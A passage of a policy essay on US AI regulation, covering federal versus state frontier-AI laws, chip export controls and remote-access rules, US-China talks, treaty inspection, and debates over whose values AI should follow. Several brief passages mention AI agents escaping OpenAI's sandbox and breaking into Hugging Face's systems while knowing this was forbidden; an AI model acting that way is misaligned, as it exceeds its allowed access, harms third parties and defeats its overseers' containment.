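Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies build advanced AI in one state and people use it in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". A model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would threaten people in every state, including those whose legislatures had done nothing. One state's law can also affect people in other states. If California makes a developer change a model, people in Texas probably get the changed model too, although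 they had no vote on the law.

Small states would also struggle to judge frontier models. Even the federal testing centre has too few specialists, and Vermont or Wyoming, each with fewer than 700,000 people, could hardly outbid AI companies to hire them. State officials may lack the security clearances to see the government's classified hacking tests. These are strong reasons for the federal government to do the testing and decide when to halt a model. They matter less for incident reports, or for audits by private firms that developers hire.

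The other main argument for pre-emption is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one "harmonized national approach". His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), is laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He fears that smaller businesses would withdraw from some states.

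CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of how much state laws slow AI adoption, not a measurement of what companies spend to comply with them.

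### The case for the states

States have acted sooner than Congress. SB 53 will have been in force for a year before the new Congress meets, and all three speakers on the panel Keith describes, including Schruers, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months. Fiefia, another speaker, called three years "a lifetime in AI". At the recent pace of one generation every 120 days, a developer would produce about nine generations of models during a three-year freeze on state laws.

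States can also test rules that Congress later adopts. The June draft's main duties for frontier developers appear to draw on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Utah is considering whether audits should be compulsory, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. If Illinois and Utah adopt different audit rules, Congress could compare the results before choosing a national rule, which it could not do under a federal ceiling.

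State laws would matter most if the federal regulator proved weak or too friendly to the companies, as happened with mortgages. In 2004 the federal office that charters national banks exempted them from many state laws against abusive lending. The economist Marco Di Maggio and two colleagues later found that national banks then made more loans with risky terms in the affected states. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis.

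An AI regulator could be especially vulnerable, because the president can probably fire its leaders at will. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and FRONTIER would let them enforce federal rules even where federal law barred stricter state rules. That would help if federal officials ignored violations, but not if they wrote weak rules.

States can be weak regulators too. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024, Colorado gave up much of its law, and Utah's legislature let its bill die. State regulation works as a safeguard only if at least one important state passes a strong law and keeps it.

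### Testing the patchwork claim

Houchin warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. For frontier safety there are three main laws so far, and they build on one another:

| Law | When it applies | Main addition for a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
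| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report most incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Have a yearly independent compliance audit |

A developer can comply with all of these duties at once. It can report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California the same day, well before California's deadline, and the Illinois audit doesn't stop it from publishing its framework. The states may define incidents differently, so lawyers would have to check each event against more than one law, but this adds paperwork without making the duties conflict. California's law also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

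The cost could still grow. If every state passed a similar law and each cost a company $1 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $50 million a year. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. Three versions are manageable, but fifty would be a real burden for the smallest companies covered.

States have created a wider patchwork of AI laws, but the strongest evidence of it comes mostly from laws that FRONTIER would not override. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. Most of them concern subjects such as deepfakes, and FRONTIER would not override rules on how AI is used. Schruers's example about age checks also comes from online safety law.

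### Deciding which law is stricter

A federal floor would work well for duties that are easy to rank. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, and two audits a year are more than one. But a state might require an audit every six months by a firm the company chooses, while federal law requires one a year by a firm the government assigns. Companies and states could spend years in court over which law is more protective. Congress could reduce these disputes by naming an agency to compare the laws one duty at a time and decide, with a right of appeal.

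The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. It generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. An AI law could similarly let states choose between the federal rules and one stricter set, which would spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules and still give states an alternative to a weak federal regulator. California's waivers have not always been secure, however. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several, including the one for the state's plan to phase out new petrol cars.

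## China, chip controls and international agreement

An American law can't stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model. Opponents of restraint therefore argue that if the United States slows down, China will carry on and overtake it. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025) warns that America could become "completely dependent on the Chinese Communist Party" for vital AI systems. In November 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI, or super intelligence, to mean AI (quoted in Frudd's *Bessent*, 2026).

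The argument is serious even for people who think advanced AI is dangerous, because if somebody will build it regardless, they may prefer the builder to be a democracy. But the argument assumes that China is close behind, can get enough chips or steal the models it can't build, and would not slow down if the US did.

### How soon China could catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had varied from about four months to 14. If only the United States slowed down, the time China would need to draw level is roughly:

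time = lead ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ slowdown)

If American developers slowed down by a factor of 1.5, they would make eight months' progress in a year. China would gain four months on them each year, so a seven-month lead would last 21 months.

| American slowdown | China starts 7 months behind | China starts 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 35 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 times | 21 months | 9 months |
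| 1.75 times | About 16 months | 7 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 3 months |

A mandatory wait between model generations would probably take more than a year to erase the US lead, while a domestic pause could erase it within months. The table assumes that Chinese progress would continue at full speed, but American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models, and slower American progress would leave less to copy. But if AI greatly speeds up research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger difference in ability, and losing it would matter more.

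### Whether China needs American chips

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, but these figures do not measure how powerful its chips are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's chip policy at the time, which is a reason for some caution about his estimate.

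The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. They have rented American chips in other countries despite the expense and legal risk, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good and plentiful. Yet Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the American chips it could legally buy. Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, even if that slows them down for a while. American controls therefore probably hold China back now, but the effect will weaken as Huawei improves.

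### Whether theft would erase the lead

The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and so has fuller access to some frontier models than the US government does. He offers no public proof, but weights can be copied like any other file, and the companies' security failures this year make the possibility hard to dismiss.

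A thief could use the stolen model, remove its safeguards and train it further. But the weights would not include the data, software and experience used to make the model, and running it for millions of users would still take a lot of chips. China would therefore fall behind again when the next American model appeared, unless it stole that one too.

Racing to build better models also makes little sense if China can steal each new American one, because China would gain the same improvements. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, a restraint that would protect the American lead.

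### Whether China would slow down too

At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as the state newspaper Global Times put it in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations". Neither statement commits anyone to train smaller models or to train them less often.

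Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that believes this has a strong reason not to stop first. It might still accept a limit that also applied to the United States, but neither government has publicly proposed one. The race argument is therefore fairly convincing against a long American pause that China does not join, but much weaker against testing, incident reporting or better security, which take developers little time.

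### Which chips need a licence

The United States can slow Chinese developers without slowing its own by controlling chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips require an export licence. Until November, exporters needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever it operated (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

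The bureau rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. It now judges each licence application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the chip, that the customer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, remain off limits.

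Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped under these approvals by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals still show how many chips the administration was willing to let Nvidia and AMD sell to China.

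### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model abroad by sending its data and software to a data centre in Malaysia, renting chips there and downloading the finished weights. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipments to China does not apply.

The department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The approvals for Chinese buyers covered more than 1,100 times as many.

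The threshold is low enough to matter for training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, about 40% of their rated speed, 750 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year and need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The rule counts linked data centres as one. A developer could still rent smaller groups of chips in several unconnected data centres, but training would be slow and awkward because chips training one model must exchange results constantly.

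The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, and operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Exporters must now check who owns a data centre's customers. They also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

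But the rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A customer could claim to be running one while training something else, which would be hard to detect without access to the data centre's records. The rule regulates remote access indirectly, through the chips. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote access directly (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

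The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is odd for a Commerce agency to say this about its own regulation, and the announcement came as Congress was questioning how the Commerce Department enforced its controls.

Much of that questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity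 List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Smuggling is hard to detect because an exporter may know only where the first buyer said it would install a chip. A location check could use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

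maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. But a chip that is always slow or stops answering would give inspectors a reason to visit. The check would not catch illegal renting, because a rented chip is where it is supposed to be.

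The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia has since weakened that objection by requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for tracking chips' locations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. But software is easier to tamper with than hardware, so the requirement does not show that the checks would stop a determined smuggler.

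### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
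| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and extend American controls to their companies if talks fail |

Eastland reports that the chip ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as permanent. The last committee chairman who needed to approve the bills did so on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill or released its final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the provisions have a good chance of passing. Trump supports keeping Blackwell chips from China, but his administration had given technical advice on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

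Opponents of the bills argue that export controls help China's chipmakers by giving them customers. In Townhall, a former congressman compares the controls to a 1998 law that treated commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. Something similar is probably happening with chips. But China has ordered few H200s since January, which suggests that it would build its own industry even if Americans were willing to sell.

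The MATCH Act targets China's chipmaking industry, because Chinese factories still buy equipment from foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. The act could do more lasting damage than a chip ban, but it needs cooperation from allies whose companies would lose sales.

### The US-China dialogue

While tightening these controls, the administration has started talking to China about AI. Officials held a first dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject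 "super intelligence".

A channel for the US and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had attacked China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. US federal law does not yet require such reports, so American officials might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

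Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the talks would also aim to share good practice for testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. The main result he announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". This understanding is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "major" could exclude many actions, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

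Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but the chip dispute could get in the way. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### An inspectorate for AI

Each side of a treaty limiting AI development would want proof that the other was obeying it. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras to check that countries do not secretly turn civilian fuel into bombs.

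The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024 took about six times the permitted number of operations.

| What a treaty might limit | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
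|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Chip stocks | Factory records and serial numbers, compared with chips on site | Smuggled chips, or output from a hidden factory |
| Size of training runs | Chip logs, and repeating random parts of the training | Runs on chips nobody declared |
| Better algorithms | Interviews, informers and spying | Almost anything researchers keep to themselves |

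In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and the developer would declare the data and steps it used between records. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got the same weights. A developer that made a false declaration would risk being caught even if inspectors repeated only a small part of the run. But inspectors would need access to secret models, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

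A stricter treaty limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but easier to violate secretly. By the earlier estimate, 750 H100s could exceed the institute's limit in about 39 days using roughly a megawatt of electricity, too little to stand out in an industrial district. Exceeding a limit of 10^26 in the same time would take 75,000 chips and about 100 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal.

Better algorithms would weaken either limit, or any other fixed compute threshold, by reducing the compute needed to build equally capable AI. Nuclear inspectors don't face the same problem, because nobody is likely to discover soon how to build a bomb with far less uranium. The institute's draft would restrict some AI research for this reason, but researchers can share new ideas by email, and inspectors couldn't find them all.

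The IAEA has also had serious failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency could similarly warn the world about a violation, but other governments would have to decide how to respond.

### Lead first, or restrain both sides first

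Bessent says that the United States "must stay ahead". Some supporters of an agreement also want to protect the American lead, because they think it would help in negotiations. Wiblin, who favours a slower race, argues that stronger export controls would put the United States in a better position if it ever sought a treaty. Others want limits on both the United States and China as soon as possible, before either has a system that the other fears or that neither can control.

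Securing a lead before negotiating makes sense only if the United States can prevent its models from being stolen, if the lead is large enough to make China accept terms, and if developers can control their models in the meantime. American leaders would also have to stop racing at some point, and none has said how large a lead would be enough. If whoever wins AI wins everything, as Trump suggests, a president who is ahead has little reason to negotiate.

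Restraining both the United States and China depends on China accepting a limit while it is behind in AI. Inspectors would need to detect cheating before it mattered, and Congress would have to accept the risk that a hidden Chinese project would succeed.

Nuclear history partly supports each view. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to submit to inspection before the Americans disarmed. It tested its own bomb three years later, and the two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This suggests that a large lead does not make a rival sign an agreement. But under a 1968 treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, in return for access to civilian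 nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. China might likewise accept a limit if the United States offered something in exchange, such as access to chips.

The main problem with waiting for a secure lead in AI before negotiating with China is that negotiations can take years. The talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban took almost five years, while the American lead in AI has averaged seven months. If an administration waits, the technology may have changed completely before negotiators agree on anything. The administration could instead keep the chip controls in place and start working with China on inspection methods now, since any later treaty would need them.

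The nuclear test ban negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground explosions, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. A first AI treaty could similarly be limited to the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect from a distance.

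## Whether national politics should set these priorities

The bills in Congress assume that elected politicians should decide how much danger from AI is acceptable. Others would leave the decision to experts, developers or humanity as a whole. Friendly AI researchers and their critics argued about this twenty years before Congress took much interest.

### Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute

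Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, was ignoring politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AI systems would get their values from the organisations that owned them, with corporations building in profit and governments political and military power. He thought only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could make these organisations protect everyone's interests, and he wanted an agency to monitor AI development.

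Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that he expected any rules Congress enforced to be "completely unworkable". He thought legislators would choose rules that sounded absolute, such as a command the AI could never override, and that no court could check whether a design was really friendly. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code. Programmers who did not understand the idea would produce code that only looked well organised. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

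Yudkowsky (2003) replied to Hibbard within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that an organisation trying to build a superintelligence for its own profit would not understand the problem well enough to succeed, and might destroy the world by accident. People fighting over the AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also argued that anyone skilled enough to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones. But he conceded that if officials could understand some feature of AI that affected outcomes voters disagreed about, that feature might be a matter of "ordinary politics".

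Several current proposals meet that condition. An official can understand a 60-day wait, a test before release or a limit on training compute, and voters can reasonably disagree about all three. Yudkowsky's doubt still applies to a law that tries to specify a model's aims, since officials can't yet inspect them.

Hibbard showed the difference when the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation. His draft required any learning machine above a set number of operations per second to start with "human happiness" as its only goal. Experts would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The speed threshold resembles today's compute thresholds, but the happiness goal is risky because, as Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI trained to make people smile might "tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces".

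Hibbard thought this example absurd. He objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that it depended on a superintelligence being worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a drawing. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, gave a good reply in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012): "capability does not imply motivation". A machine could know exactly what people want and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was not allowed, which supports Muehlhauser's point.

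By 2012 Hibbard was more worried about an AI that served its "wealthy and powerful human masters" than about one that misunderstood people. He called the first danger political and the second technical, and thought the political problem was harder. Muehlhauser doubted that even an educated public could make wise decisions about AI, but suspected that experts might do no better. Hibbard agreed that both groups could be unwise, but pointed out that public movements had achieved a good deal in consumer safety, civil rights and arms control.

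Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. The institute that opposed him, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also changed its mind about government and wants a treaty that would stop most advanced AI development. Hibbard asked less of governments because he thought slowing development was impossible.

### Who could decide instead

Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because the voters who would suffer from a bad decision can vote them out. Sanders made this argument for his ban on superintelligence. But most voters know little about how AI works, and elections every two years give them only a rough way to express a view on it.

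Experts could set these priorities with some protection from electoral pressure. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed making more policy the way the Fed sets interest rates, particularly on questions that are technical, take years to play out and require some pain before the benefits arrive. AI safety fits all three criteria. But Blinder would have left decisions that depend mainly on values to politicians, and many of the best AI experts work for the companies they would be judging. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would also struggle to protect expert officials from being fired by the president.

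**Developers** know the most about their own systems. Yudkowsky trusted the leading researchers for this reason in 2001, and Amodei has similar confidence in Anthropic. July's attack is a serious reason to doubt developers' judgment, since OpenAI knew more about its sandbox than any official did and still wrongly trusted it. A developer also gains from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. Even Anthropic wants a federal law, though one that leaves companies considerable freedom.

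The worst risks would fall on all of humanity, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so nearly everyone a runaway AI could harm cannot vote in US elections. No world body can inspect OpenAI's computers or order it to stop, but the US government can because the leading companies are on its territory. People elsewhere therefore depend on American politicians to protect them, at least until there is a treaty.

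### Deciding how safe AI must be

Deciding how safe AI must be involves two questions that different people should answer. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Whether to accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for better medicines depends on what people value, and knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to decide that for everybody else.

Nuclear regulation keeps the choice of an acceptable risk fairly separate from the technical work of calculating it. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a reactor, the chance of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all the other accidents Americans face. Appointed officials chose the 0.1% after asking for public comment, and engineers calculate whether a reactor meets it.

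Congress could set a similar goal for AI, but nobody can yet calculate whether a model meets it. Experts who call a model "safe enough" are therefore partly giving their own view of how much risk people should accept. This is a reason for Congress to make testers report their uncertainty, and to leave the decision to someone the public can hold responsible.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A harder question for national politics is whose values a powerful AI should follow. Yudkowsky's answer was coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the wishes people would share.

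He explained "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the truth. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for everyone, and for much harder choices:

1. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be.
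2. Include how people would influence one another as they "had grown up farther together".
3. Act only where the resulting wishes are clear and mostly agree, and leave other choices open.

Yudkowsky's proposal gives more weight to strong and settled wishes, so the majority would not always win. He wrote that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the AI simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win. He also thought it should be easier for people to block something than to make it happen, and that the system should fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

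The programmers would get no extra say. To show why, Yudkowsky imagined terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a moral mistake. He would not want them to build their present beliefs into it. He would advise them to include the whole world and look beyond what they believe today, so he should follow the same advice.

Hibbard objected that people's wishes might never converge, however much they learned. He also argued that while one careful group worked on the problem, a company or government could build a superintelligence with other values or take over the group's project. He described how the US government had stopped a Wisconsin professor from publicising an encryption device after a 1977 patent application.

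Nobody could check the result, either. A voter who loses an election can see the count, but someone who disliked the AI's decision could only be told that a wiser version of themselves would approve. Yudkowsky saw this danger in human politics, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's true wishes while that person protests. He thought an AI's predictions could be reliable enough to justify a different rule, but people would have to trust the AI before they could confirm that.

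Yudkowsky did not keep every detail of his proposal, and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the 2004 text obsolete almost immediately. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the idea as suitable only for someone "extremely confident" that they can align an AI to complicated goals. No developer can honestly claim that confidence now, so Congress can't use the idea as a standard for today's models.

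A more modest method is to ask people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. Unlike extrapolated volition, this process produces votes that anyone can count, but it recorded only the present opinions of people in one country.

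### When a government defines acceptable values

The US government already has rules about the values of the AI models it buys. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

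Most people would accept those principles in the abstract. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and uses it as the main example of bias. A Democratic president could keep the word "neutrality" and name a different dogma. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a supplier that breaks them and does not fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

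A government has to choose what it buys, and the order says that officials should hesitate to regulate private AI models. The order's effects could still spread beyond government purchases, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government. But the order does not make a model less likely to attack a computer network or deceive its developers. A politician could use an order like this to satisfy voters who want "good values" in AI without addressing dangerous behaviour.

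National politics is therefore better suited to setting limits on harm than to choosing an AI's wider outlook. People with very different politics can agree that an AI should not kill anyone or seize control of a power grid. On contested moral questions, a law would impose the winning party's answer on the losers and on foreign users, and the winners of the next election might reverse it.

### What the polls measure

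According to figures Wiblin cites, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin gives no source for the four-in-five figure, but it matches a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security", so some respondents may have been thinking about their personal information.

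Fewer polls ask about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit it for now, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Few people would oppose waiting for proof of safety, and the result does not show what respondents would give up to get it.

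Opinion on AI safety has not divided much by party, at least on the broadest questions. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties differed much more on regulation, with about 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the government to regulate AI. That gap may partly reflect who was president. Both surveys are more than a year old and predate the Hugging Face attack.

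Data centres divide the parties more. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). If about 300 of the respondents were Republicans, their margin of error would be nearly six points, so it is unclear whether most Republicans were opposed. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans were opposed, in an exit poll of thousands of voters.

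### What the midterms show

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% chose "crucial" and 33% "major". They say the question was about data centres alone, while other accounts include AI. With either wording, a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about human extinction could have given the same answer.

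Exit polls also tend to exaggerate the importance of the issues they ask about, because a voter can call five or six things a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a pre-election poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but did not rank them near the top of their concerns. Wiblin, who wants tougher AI laws, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

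Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. All the measures were in ten states, and 21 were in Ohio. Communities probably held votes where opponents of data centres were already organised, so the results overstate how strongly the whole country would support restrictions.

The reasons people give make these votes weak evidence about superintelligence. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage such as water use, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company could answer most of these complaints by building in another state, paying for its own power or using less water, without making its models any safer.

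CBS News found that people who think AI will do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see from home and vote on directly. Opposition to them may be partly a protest against AI, but Congress cannot infer from it whether voters would prefer audits, licensing or a ban.

### Campaign money

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in response. It supports transparency rules and chip export controls and raised nearly $50 million.

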